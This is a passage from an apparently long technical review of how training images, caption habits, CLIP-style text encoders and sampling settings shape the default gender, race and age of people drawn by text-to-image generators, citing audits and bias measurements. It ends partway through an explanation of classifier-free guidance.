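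The emergency scenes also allow a comparison by developer. On Tang and colleagues' overall bias score, the Chinese models Seedream 5 and Qwen-Image-2 scored 24.4 and 23.7, almost the same as GPT Image 1.5 (24.6) and FLUX.2 pro (24.4). Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored lowest, at 17.6. The only two open models in the test, Qwen-Image-2512 from China and FLUX.1 dev from Germany, scored highest, at 37.1 and 36.7. Safeguards or prompt rewriting in the commercial services could explain this gap, but two open models are too few to establish that.

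All these comparisons group models by where the company is based, which only roughly indicates where its data come from. A Chinese developer can train on English-language web images, and an American one can buy photographs from anywhere. Wei and colleagues note that nobody has publicly audited the Chinese models' training data as thoroughly as researchers have audited LAION. Chinese and Western models may have learned from much the same pictures, so the finding that their defaults are similar is consistent with the idea that defaults follow the data.

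## How training images and captions set the default

Both the images and the captions in an image generator's training data can skew its defaults. The images may show more men than women. The captions may also mention gender more often for some people than for others. This matters because "a photo of an engineer" most resembles the captions that leave gender out, so a neutral prompt draws mainly on the people who appear with those captions. Bayes' rule shows how the images and the captions combine. For training images of engineers:

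P(woman | ungendered) / P(man | ungendered) = [P(woman) / P(man)] × [P(ungendered | woman) / P(ungendered | man)]

"Ungendered" means that the caption does not give the person's gender. The first bracket is the ratio of women to men in the images. The second is how often captions omit gender for women, divided by how often they omit it for men. If captions omit gender equally often for both, the second bracket equals 1, and the ratio of women to men behind the ungendered captions is the same as in the images. If they omit it half as often for women as for men, that ratio is half the ratio in the images.

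### Who appears in the images

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most complete count of people in a web-scale training set. The captions in LAION-400M are alt-text, the descriptions that web pages supply for people who cannot see the pictures. The researchers collected about 376 million captioned images in September 2022 and used software to draw a box around each person it detected. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels became unreliable below that size, which left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

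About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people made up about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no clear race, so white people were over 55% of those with a racial label. Two human raters checked the race labels on 648 images. They agreed with the software (a kappa of 0.638) almost as much as with each other (0.654), which reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the software.

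Two smaller studies used human raters throughout. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) labelled a sample of Conceptual Captions, which contains 3.3 million web images with cleaned-up alt-text. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) did the same for part of COCO, a set of Flickr photographs captioned by paid crowdworkers.

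| Collection | People labelled | Men | Women | Men's share, leaving out unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 199.9 million | 42% | 35% | 55% |
| Conceptual Captions (sample) | 35,347 | 63.6% | 35.1% | 64% |
| COCO (validation images) | 28,315 | 47.4% | 23.7% | 67% |

All three collections contain more men than women, and far more light-skinned or white people than others. Only 226 of the 15,762 COCO images (1.4%) showed a darker-skinned woman. But the figures do not show that uncurated web data are more skewed than a hand-built set. Garcia and colleagues conclude that Conceptual Captions is more unbalanced than COCO because the gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points instead of 23.7. However, the COCO raters marked 26.6% of people as "unsure", which shrinks every gap. Leaving those people out makes COCO slightly more male than Conceptual Captions. The skin-tone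 comparison reverses in the same way, with 7.5 lighter-skinned people for each darker-skinned person in COCO and 5.1 in Conceptual Captions.

The surplus of men in LAION-400M can only partly explain why CLIP treats men as the default gender, though Girrbach and colleagues present it as the explanation. A 55–45 split is much too even to account for occupations that models draw as almost entirely male, and it cannot account at all for models that draw mostly women for "a person". The people a model draws for an occupation or activity depend on who appears with those particular words in the training data, and this varies a great deal. In the Conceptual Captions sample, 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women were doing sports, while 21% of the men and 42.8% of the women were posing.

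### Which topics go with which group

To find such associations across LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model, which takes images as input and produces text, describe each detected person. They converted the descriptions into numbers and used sparse autoencoders, networks that break such numbers down into recurring features, to identify topics. They then calculated the pointwise mutual information between each group i and topic t:

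PMI(i, t) = log [P(i, t) / (P(i) · P(t))]

The value is zero when group and topic are unrelated, and log 2 when they occur together twice as often as they would by chance. The table gives the researchers' condensed lists for five of their seven racial groups.

| Perceived race | Topics most associated with men | Topics most associated with women |
|---|---|---|
| White | Men's health, hockey, ageing, motor racing, management | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, BMX freestyle, flowers, surfing |
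| Black | Basketball, football, assault and injury, championships, population growth | Sports and gymnastics, consumer confidence, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty, cultural policy |
| East Asian | Anime and comics, video games, martial arts, Chinese culture, energy and weapons | Anime and comics, Chinese culture, school and languages, Asian car brands, pets and dolls |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, military, public service, drought and deserts | Islam, data protection, hardware modding, archaeology, culture |
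| South Asian | Kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions, Bollywood, Islam | Indian religions, kabaddi, traditional music, Bollywood, Islam |

Girrbach and colleagues point out that topics such as health, ageing, pregnancy and flowers are generic, and take this as confirmation that white people are the default in the dataset. The pattern fits the idea of an unmarked group, because images of pregnancy and management show white people more often than chance would predict, even though neither topic has anything to do with being white. A model that learned from these images would therefore tend to draw a white manager.

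Part of the pattern may come from the method. The researchers found training examples for their race classifier by searching the alt-text for countries and other terms linked to each group. A classifier trained this way may recognise a South Asian man at a cricket match more readily than the same man at a desk, whose box may be among the more than half with no racial label. The regional topics would then look more typical of South Asians than they are. A few entries, such as data protection for Middle Eastern women, look like noise.

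The crime results use the original alt-text, so they avoid the problems with machine-written descriptions but not those with the race classifier. Girrbach and colleagues took 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole dataset. Men's share was 57% higher, Black people's was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% lower. A neutral prompt about a crime would therefore draw on training images with a different mix of people than a neutral prompt about an office, even in the same model.

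### Do the associations carry over to models?

Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well these imbalances predict a model's defaults. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that each appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they selected images whose captions included it and that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They calculated the same share for images that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 made from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable images per word.

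CLIP produces no images, so they measured how closely it matched each word c with photographs of women (F) and of men (M):

d(c) = [mean cos(x, c) for x in F − mean cos(y, c) for y in M] / standard deviation of cos(w, c) over all images w

The cosine, cos, is larger when CLIP represents a picture and a word more similarly. A positive d(c) means the word is closer to the pictures of women.

For Stable Diffusion, the correlation between the share in the data and the share in the output was 0.80. This means a linear fit accounts for about 64% of the variation between words (R² ≈ 0.64). For CLIP, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the test photographs. Fitting curves instead of straight lines improved this by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results as 60–70% of gender bias being linearly predictable from the data.

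That summary is easy to misread, because R² measures only how well the data predict which words lean more towards women than others. It would be just as high if a model drew 20 percentage points fewer women than the data for every word, so it cannot show whether models exaggerate the imbalances in their data. The result is also only a correlation, since nobody changed the images and retrained the model. And the two versions of Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of the larger LAION-5B rather than from LAION-400M itself, though the researchers expect them to be similar. But a correlation of 0.80 over more than two thousand words is strong evidence that gender defaults follow the data word by word, as Haspelmath's frequency account would predict.

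The same test for race was inconclusive. Because of the imbalance in the images, too few of the words occurred often enough with non-white people for a reliable estimate.

This method counts every caption that contains the word, so a picture captioned "female mechanic" counts as much toward the figure for "mechanic" as one captioned "mechanic", even though a neutral prompt resembles only the caption that doesn't mention gender.

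### What people leave out of captions

People who describe a scene tend to leave out what they take for granted. The resulting difference between what is there and what people write is called reporting bias. For example, people mention that something is missing mainly when they expected to see it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues looked at 5,070 descriptions in each of three languages and found negations in 27 of the English, 20 of the German and 11 of the Dutch ones. One Dutch describer wrote that some children were not wearing any clothes, though few people would mention that children were dressed.

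Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) report in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* that the instructions for COCO caption writers included "describe all the important parts of the scene". Each worker therefore had to decide whether a person's race was important. Zhao and colleagues searched the resulting captions for racial terms and estimated that workers used one for 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of people who appeared Black, or 18 times as often. The estimate assumes that the training photographs show the same mix of people as the validation photographs, for which the researchers had labels. Of the captions that called someone white, 26.9% also mentioned a person of another race.

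van Miltenburg and colleagues found an even clearer rule in descriptions of 1,014 photographs from Flickr30K, another captioned collection. Dutch and German describers named a person as white only to contrast them with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English descriptions had five exceptions. Describers could still hint that a person was white with words such as "blonde", and they sometimes had an obvious reason to mention ethnicity, as with Scotsmen in kilts. But the same asymmetry in three languages makes it unlikely to be a quirk of English or of one group of workers. It also depends on who is looking. In an example that van Miltenburg and colleagues take from earlier work, English describers called a woman "Asian", while Chinese describers called her "middle-aged".

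COCO captions mention race far more often for Black people than for white people, but this difference has almost no direct effect on a white default. Captions omit race for 99.46% of Black people and 99.97% of white people, so by Bayes' rule, leaving out the captions with racial terms reduces the ratio of Black to white people by only about half of one percent. The mix of people in the photographs matters far more, since lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by 7.5 to 1. Web alt-text may mention race more often than COCO captions do, so its effect could be larger. Measuring this would require knowing how often captions name each group's race in a collection such as LAION. Even rare racial terms can affect what a model draws when a prompt names a group, but that is separate from the default.

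Gender works differently because the ordinary nouns for people usually include it. In the English descriptions of the Flickr30K images, 760 began with "A man" and 367 with "A woman". People describing the images in Dutch and German also routinely named men and women. Mentioning gender becomes optional when the noun is an occupation, because "mechanic" is enough to refer to the person. One would therefore expect people to specify a worker's gender when it is the less usual one for the occupation.

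### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its data?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this while investigating a puzzle. Training rewards a model for reproducing its data, so why would its output be more skewed than the data? They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with the English part of LAION-5B for 62 occupations. For each occupation o, they calculated amplification as

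A(o) = |G(o) − 50| − |T(o) − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the output is further from an even split than the data. They generated 500 images per occupation for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with 500 random training images whose captions contained the occupation. CLIP assigned the gender labels, and the researchers excluded occupations that leaned towards different genders in the data and the output.

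By this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average. However, 59.5% of the training captions indicated gender, while none of the prompts did. Captions also mentioned gender more often for the less common group. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a gendered caption, compared with 30% of those showing men. Across occupations, the share of women in the images correlated negatively (−0.458) with the share of captions containing a female indicator. This supports the view that people mention gender when it is unusual for the occupation, rather than always treating men as the norm.

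Some captions indicate gender unintentionally. Seshadri and colleagues also inferred gender from first names, so "Brad Draper, percussion teacher" could count as gendered although its writer only meant to identify him. This doesn't affect the default, because a prompt without a name still resembles captions without names more closely than captions with them.

Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts. They removed gendered captions, selected the 500 captions most similar in wording to each prompt, or did both. In a final test, they used the training captions as prompts.

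| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions with the occupation | Four neutral prompts | 12.57 points |
| Random captions, gendered ones removed | Four neutral prompts | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | Four neutral prompts | 6.76 points |
| Most similar captions, gendered ones removed | Four neutral prompts | 4.35 points |
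| Random captions with the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 points |
| Random captions, gendered ones removed | The same captions | 2.05 points |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts, partly because many occupation words have several meanings. Some random captions with the word "president" described the heads of a cricket board and a local business association, whereas the model usually drew a national leader. Captions that resembled the prompt also mostly accompanied pictures of national leaders.

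The 0.68-point figure slightly overstates how closely the model follows its training data. Many captions in that test stated the gender, and the model followed them 98.41% of the time, so it had little chance to show a default. The 2.05-point figure for ungendered captions is a better estimate of the gap that remains when prompts and captions match exactly. For ordinary prompts, the remaining gap also depends on the wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The captions cannot explain all of this gap. Other possible sources are associations in the text encoder and the guidance setting during sampling.

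### The engineers behind ungendered captions

Seshadri and colleagues use engineers to illustrate how the captions produce this effect. Women make up 25% of the people in all the training images of engineers, 40% of those with gendered captions and 10% of those with ungendered ones. These three figures are enough to work out how often captions give each gender. Let s be the share of captions that are gendered:

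0.40s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.25, so s = 0.5

Half of the captions are gendered. Bayes' rule then gives the rate for each group:

P(gendered | woman) = 0.40 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.8

P(gendered | man) = 0.60 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.4

So captions give the gender of 80% of the women and 40% of the men. In a set of 1,000 images, the numbers are as follows:

| Caption | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered | 200 | 300 | 40% |
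| Ungendered | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| All | 250 | 750 | 25% |

If a model draws women in 10% of its images for "an engineer" and women make up 25% of the engineers in its training images, it appears to amplify the imbalance by 15 points. But if women make up only 10% of the engineers in training images whose captions resemble the prompt, the model matches those images. The user still gets nine men for every woman, but the likely cause is accurate learning from captions that mention gender more often for women, rather than faulty learning.

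The cause affects which remedies could work. Suppose a developer adds 250 more images of women engineers, with the same kind of captions as before. Women now make up 40% of the engineers in the collection, but 200 of the 250 new captions are gendered. The images with ungendered captions now show 100 women and 450 men, so women are only 18% of that group. Removing gender words from all the original captions instead would raise the share to 25% without adding any images. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because what they learn from "a woman engineer" also affects what they draw for "an engineer". Still, the calculation shows why counting images alone can poorly predict the default.

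In occupations where most workers are women, the same captioning habit should skew the default toward women. If captions often say "male nurse" and seldom "female nurse", the images captioned only "nurse" will show a higher share of women than images of nurses overall. Caption writing could therefore exaggerate majorities of either gender. It would not explain why the five models in the everyday-scenes audit exaggerated male majorities much more reliably than female ones. The surplus of men in the images is a more plausible cause of that difference.

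### When machines write the captions

Much of this evidence concerns alt-text, but developers of newer image generators increasingly train on captions written by vision-language models. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues describe this practice as now standard and credit OpenAI's DALL·E 3 with popularising it. *i1* (2026), a fully open recipe for training an image generator, uses five machine-written captions for each image.

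In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) assembled 103.8 million images, largely from LAION and other web sources, and captioned them with four models. In an automatic audit of about 5 million of the images, men and women appeared in roughly equal numbers. European and North American settings were dominant, medium skin tones were the most common, and adults appeared more often than children, teenagers or older people. The images themselves are therefore unlikely to make a model favour men overall, though the audit does not give the gender balance for individual occupations.

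About 13% of MONET's images come from other image generators, including Flux Schnell, which drew mostly men in the audit by Wei and colleagues. When the prompts for such images leave gender open, the older model's default enters the newer model's training data. The direction of any resulting drift is hard to predict. In an example from *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025), repeated fine-tuning on generated images shifted pictures of occupations towards women.

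Machine-written captions could weaken the effect of reporting bias or reproduce it, depending on which details they include. In the engineer example, if the captioning model used "a person" for everyone, all 1,000 captions would be ungendered, and the share of women in the pool for a neutral prompt would rise from 10% to 25%. If the captioning model instead specified gender whenever it was visible, very few captions would be ungendered, perhaps mostly those of people with their backs turned. A prompt such as "an engineer" would then resemble hardly any training caption, so the image model would have to generalise from captions that almost always specify a gender, and Bayes' rule could not predict the default. If each image had several captions, one might contain "woman" and another "person", which would put the same image in both pools.

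Captioning models have learned to leave out some of the same details that people do. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that models often used "Black" or "African-American" for Black people but did not use "white" or "Caucasian" for white people. *VisBias* (2025) found "asian" among the words that distinguished several models' descriptions of Asian people from their descriptions of white men. The evidence on gender is only suggestive. Girrbach and colleagues reproduce four sample captions from InternVL3-8B. Two describe "a woman" and two "a person", one of them in a thobe and headscarf of the kind that men wear in the Gulf. Four selected examples cannot establish a rate, but it would be worth measuring because InternVL3-8B is also one of MONET's captioners.

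Longer captions can also add stereotypes. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared COCO's human captions, which average 11 words, with three sets of machine-enriched ones. The longest set, ShareGPT4V, averaged 166 words and gave the wrong gender in 2.5% of cases. Hirota and colleagues also measured how much gender-stereotypical information the captions contained by training classifiers to guess a person's gender from them. The classifier trained on ShareGPT4V captions scored 17.4 points higher than one trained on human captions, compared with 1.2 points higher for the shortest enriched set. They report an almost perfect relationship between this gap and the number of objects the captions covered, though it rests on four sets of captions. When they trained a captioning model on each set, it mostly reproduced or increased the bias. They did not train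 an image generator, but another of MONET's captioners, ShareGPT4V-7B, learned from captions of this kind.

Evidence that captioners notice different objects for men and women is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that one system was less likely to mention a tie when the wearer was a woman, even after they controlled for the size and position of objects. Of the 500 types of object they started with, 23 showed a gender difference, but 500 tests at the usual 95% confidence level would produce about 25 such differences by chance.

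Machine captions may also change which pictures are labeled "engineer". The person who wrote the alt-text for a portrait on a company's website often knew the sitter's job. A captioning model has only the picture, so it would presumably write "engineer" when it detects a hard hat or a set of plans and "a woman in a blue shirt" when it does not. If so, the images captioned "engineer" would be the ones that most resemble the stereotype.

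The instruction given to a captioning model also affects how much its captions say. Oh and colleagues gave one model the same photographs with two instructions. In the first 64 words of each caption, the model made an average of 15.2 claims about the picture under one instruction and 11.3 under the other. The study sorted claims into eight types, including objects, attributes and lighting, but had no separate type for gender or race, so the comparison does not show whether the instruction changed whose gender or race the captions mentioned.

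Developers already run experiments that could measure how captions affect defaults. Aubin and colleagues trained five image generators on the same photographs with captions from different models, but they scored the results on image quality and on how well each picture matched its prompt. Oh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Brack and others that varied the length, density and persona of training captions and evaluated the image models trained on them. To isolate the effect of mentioning gender or race in captions, such an experiment would keep the images fixed, change only whether the captions mention these attributes, and count how often each group appears when the prompt mentions neither.

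## How the text encoder represents an unnamed person

Developers of image generators usually take an existing text encoder and leave it unchanged while they train the image model. Associations that the encoder learned from its own data can therefore affect the gender, race and other attributes that a generator gives a person by default, separately from the images and captions used to train the image model. Researchers can measure these associations directly in CLIP because it represents images and text as vectors in the same space.

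### Scoring captions against a picture

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and the other does the same for a text. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the English-language web. Training raised the similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowered its similarity to the other captions in the same batch. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of picture x and caption c:

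cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

To classify a picture, a user writes several captions and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the picture. In an invented example, a portrait scores 0.26 with "a photo of a person" and 0.25 with "a photo of a white person". The caption that doesn't mention race scores higher, so the portrait counts as unmarked for race. Repeating this over thousands of portraits shows how often each group goes unmarked.

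### Whose portraits match "a photo of a person"

In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) ran this test on 86,744 portraits from the FairFace dataset, which crowdworkers had labelled for perceived race, gender and age. They compared "A photo of a person" separately with seven captions that named a race, two that named a gender and nine that named an age range. They removed pictures at random until the groups were equal in size, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

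| Competing captions | Group in the picture | "A photo of a person" scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Seven races | White | 47.9% |
| | Middle Eastern | under 17% |
| | Black, Latino | at most 5.0% |
| | East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian | under 1.5% |
| Two genders | Men | 26.7% |
| | Women | 15.2% |
| Nine age ranges | Under 10 | under 1% |
| | 20–29 | 48.4% |
| | 30–39 | 57.9% |
| | 40–49 | 56.1% |
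| | 50–59 | 39.2% |
| | Over 70 | 6.7% |

The difference is much larger for race than for gender. Men went unmarked more often than women, but CLIP still matched almost three-quarters of the men to a gendered caption. Picking one of the three captions at random would have left more men unmarked.

Age and gender also interacted. Among people in their fifties, the caption without an age was the best match for 47.4% of men and 25.3% of women. Among teenagers, it was the best match slightly more often for girls, whose pictures more often matched a caption naming their gender. The gap widened when race was included. For people in their fifties, the caption without an age was the best match for 60.8% of white men and 20.2% of Black women.

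These age results do not explain why the image generators in the audits mostly produced people under 40, since CLIP left people in their forties unmarked about as often as people in their thirties.

Wolfe and Caliskan also calculated the average cosine similarity between pictures of people in the same group. It was 0.573 for white people and 0.626 for Indians, and it was 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women. They take a higher value to mean that CLIP gives more weight to what the group has in common. Some of the difference may instead arise because people in some groups look more alike. Children under three, who look fairly similar, had the highest value of any age range (0.692).

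### Why white faces go unmarked

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024), Hausladen, Knott and colleagues repeated the race measurement on three collections of faces. CausalFace contains computer-generated faces that differ in one attribute at a time, while FairFace and UTKFace contain real photographs. The neutral caption scored higher for 51.15% of white faces in CausalFace, 54.12% in FairFace and 32.58% in UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues call this share "markedness", so a high score means that a group is *un*marked in the usual sense. The shares differ by more than 20 percentage points, so the result depends on the images as well as on CLIP.

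They also found that, among computer-generated faces, Asian women's were closest to neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person" and Black men's were furthest. If CLIP represented a person as a white man, white men's faces should have been closest. White faces seem to go unmarked because they match the caption naming their race only weakly, rather than because they match "person" especially well.

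Frequency could explain why that caption is weak. In theory, a perfectly trained model of CLIP's type gives a caption a score that rises with

log [P(c | x) / P(c)]

This is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing picture x multiplies the probability of caption c. Suppose 55% of the people in the training images are white, as are 55% of those with a racial label in LAION-400M. Even if captions used "white" only for white people, seeing a white face would make the word at most 1/0.55, or 1.8, times as likely on average. For a group that makes up 5% of people, the limit is 20 times. A common group's name adds little information, so it has little advantage over "person". With men at 55% and women at 45%, the limits are 1.8 and 2.2, which fits the smaller gap for gender.

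The explanation is incomplete, because Middle Eastern people are also rare in LAION but went unmarked more often than Black people did. OpenAI has not released CLIP's own training data, so outsiders cannot check each group's share of it.

CLIP's results also depend on the choice of captions. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that adding "child" to a list of labels changed how often CLIP put faces into crime-related and non-human categories. Wolfe and Caliskan tested one version of CLIP with one form of wording, and "a photo of a male person" is not how most people would describe a man.

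### From the encoder to the image

Stable Diffusion uses only the text half of CLIP, so its default depends on how close a neutral prompt is to each explicit version. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares neutral, masculine and feminine prompts in versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. The neutral prompts were closer to the masculine than to the feminine ones in the encoder's output, during denoising and in the finished images. This was true of both OpenAI's CLIP, used in version 1.4, and OpenCLIP, used in the other two.

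The study concludes that the gender bias originates in the text embedding. That is plausible, but an image model trained on similarly skewed pictures could produce the same pattern even if the encoder were unbiased. A CLIP encoder also does not guarantee a male default. Stable Diffusion XL uses CLIP encoders too, yet it drew mostly women for "a person" in the audit by Weinmann and colleagues.

The link is more direct in generators that adjust an image to raise its CLIP score. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that CLIP associates being American with being white. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* recounts that these generators could lighten the skin of a Black person in the starting image when the prompt named a national identity.

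### Balanced images with biased embeddings

To separate the encoder's effect from that of the training images, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, trained a diffusion model from scratch on balanced images of nurses, philosophers and people in general. They gave it embeddings in which "nurse" was closer to "woman", "philosopher" was closer to "man", and "person" was about equally far from both. The model generated mostly women for "nurse", mostly men for "philosopher", and a roughly even split for "person".

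A perfectly trained model would have reproduced the balance in the images wherever the encoder placed the words. The skew therefore suggests that the model learned imperfectly, probably because a network tends to respond similarly to similar inputs.

Kuchlous and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently strong bias in the embeddings must skew the output. Let d be the distance between the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse". The proof assumes that a change in the embedding changes the network's prediction by at most L times as much. It also assumes that the images for "woman nurse" and "man nurse" hardly overlap, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − ε. If T is the length of the denoising process and d ≤ ε / (L√T), then:

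TV(nurse, woman nurse) ≤ ε

TV(nurse, man nurse) ≥ 1 − 2ε

Because L limits how strongly the network responds to a change in the prompt, its predictions for the two nearby prompts stay close throughout denoising. The sum of their squared differences over time limits how far apart the two distributions of images can be, which gives the first line. The second line follows because a distribution close to that of "woman nurse" must be far from that of "man nurse". With ε = 0.05, the images for "nurse" would differ from those for "woman nurse" by at most 5% and from those for "man nurse" by at least 90%.

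Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the required closeness is "extremely strong". The theorem covers a neutral prompt that is almost identical to an explicit one, and it doesn't show how much a slight bias in the embedding would matter. The experiment is better evidence about moderate biases, although it covers only three kinds of prompt.

The experiment shows that balancing the images may not be enough. The imbalances in LAION also predict CLIP's associations fairly well, so skewed web data can affect a default through both the encoder and the image model. A developer who rebalances the image model's data but keeps the old encoder leaves the encoder's influence in place. Replacing only the encoder would not help much either if nine out of ten engineers in images with ungendered captions were still men.

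Developers often use CLIP to score how well images match their prompts, so a biased CLIP can also make a balanced generator look worse. Suppose that pictures of female nurses score 0.28 for the prompt "a nurse" and pictures of male nurses score 0.24. A generator that draws only women then averages 0.28, while one that draws equal numbers of women and men averages 0.26, so a developer who chose the model with the higher score would choose the more skewed one.

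Audits that use CLIP to measure bias have a related problem. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) uses CLIP to compare images of "a person" with images of named groups. It justifies this choice by saying that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the same embeddings, but this also means that CLIP may share the bias it is used to measure.

### Where the model settles an open detail

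The text encoder can change the odds that the model draws a man or a woman. But it gives a prompt the same embedding every time, so when one run produces a man and the next a woman, the difference comes from the random noise.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers where this choice can be detected. They generated images from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person" with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and labelled the people with a separate classifier. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict those labels from the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces. The probes predicted the labels better after self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, than after cross-attention layers, which bring in the text. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention combines scattered hints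 in the noise, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into a consistent person.

Changing the activations supported this. The measure of gender imbalance was 0.564 before any change, equivalent to a 90–10 split. Pushing the self-attention activations towards randomly chosen genders reduced it to 0.085, or about 56–44. Doing the same after cross-attention reduced it only to 0.365, or about 76–24.

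Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the model sets these attributes in self-attention. That may be right for individual images, but it does not rule out the encoder as a cause of the default. With the prompt fixed, any difference between runs must come from the noise, even if the embedding has already raised the probability of generating a man to 90%.

### When it settles

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium while the picture was still forming. They used about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated images. Some questions were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt was "capital letter a".

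At step 6 of 28, the system answered 66.6% of the questions about open details correctly. A vision-language model given only the partly formed image answered 43.5% correctly. Without any activations, the system still got 35.9% right, so it could guess many of the answers, but the activations contained information about the final picture before it was visible.

Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as accurate at step 6 as later. Accuracy for clothing, hair and colours improved more as denoising continued. Yamamoto and colleagues grouped apparent age with clothing, hair and facial expression, and reported no separate results for gender or race. They caution that a wrong answer at an early step may only mean that their system failed to read information that was already there.

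To find where the model handles an attribute, researchers generated pairs of images from prompts that differed in one detail, such as a red or a blue door. They then ranked 1,375 components of the model by their estimated influence. Swapping the outputs of the top 32 between the two runs changed the attribute in 86% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random components. A few components in the model's early layers ranked highly for every attribute, while the other influential ones varied by attribute. The text had less influence as denoising went on. These prompts stated the attribute, so the results may not apply to details that a prompt leaves open.

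In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) measured when demographic attributes become fixed during image generation. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", added a word such as "old" partway through, and checked whether the final image showed it. Weather and style became fixed early, and gender and age usually around the middle. Ethnicity became fixed later in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux generally fixed attributes earlier than the older models. The prompt also had to be changed earlier to produce unusual combinations, such as a male cashier or a female football player. It seems harder to move the image away from the stereotype once the model has worked longer from the neutral prompt.

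### Language models as encoders

Many newer generators no longer rely on CLIP alone. SANA uses a language model as its encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux combine CLIP with T5, a language model trained only on text. Researchers cannot run Wolfe and Caliskan's test on an encoder like T5, which has no image encoder to score captions against, so the CLIP percentages do not carry over. They can still measure whether "engineer" is closer to "man engineer" or "woman engineer". Text-only training could well produce similar associations, since people also leave out what they take for granted when they write without pictures.

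Distances between embeddings may also reveal less about multimodal diffusion transformers, the design used in Stable Diffusion 3.5, because the encoder's output is only the starting point for a representation that changes as the image forms. The image and the encoded prompt interact in every block of these models, as *Draw and Tell* (2026) describes. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that the prompt's meaning does not simply stay with the tokens that encoded it. Yamamoto and colleagues cite a related study of single-person images by Dahary and others (October 2026), which found that the text side of such a model contained substantial information about the final picture even at early steps.

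Generators with language-model encoders showed no common default gender. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, SANA drew almost only women, while Flux Schnell drew mostly men. In a separate test of Flux, Zaleska and colleagues got 61% women before they changed any activations.

Kolors provides the clearest hint that such an encoder can matter. It encodes prompts with the language model ChatGLM, and it produced almost no images of women when the neutral prompt was in Chinese. The image model was the same for both languages, so the difference must have started with how the system represented the words.

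## How sampling settings and faster models shift the default

The same trained image generator can have several defaults, depending on how it is run. Whoever runs it chooses how strongly each image should follow the prompt and how many denoising steps to take, and these settings can change the mix of people even if the network, text encoder and prompt stay the same. Sampling might therefore explain the amplification that remained in Stable Diffusion after Seshadri and colleagues had allowed for the mismatch between captions and prompts. Companies also replace slow generators with faster versions trained to imitate them, and the faster versions may have different defaults.

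### How guidance works

A diffusion model that simply follows its prompt tends to match it rather loosely. Most systems strengthen the match with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer replaces some captions with an empty one, the null prompt, so the network also learns to remove noise without being told what the image shows. When the system generates an image, it repeats these operations at every step:

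1. The network predicts the noise in the current image, given the user's prompt.
2. It predicts the noise again, given the null prompt.
3. The system subtracts the second prediction from the first, which leaves the prompt's own contribution.
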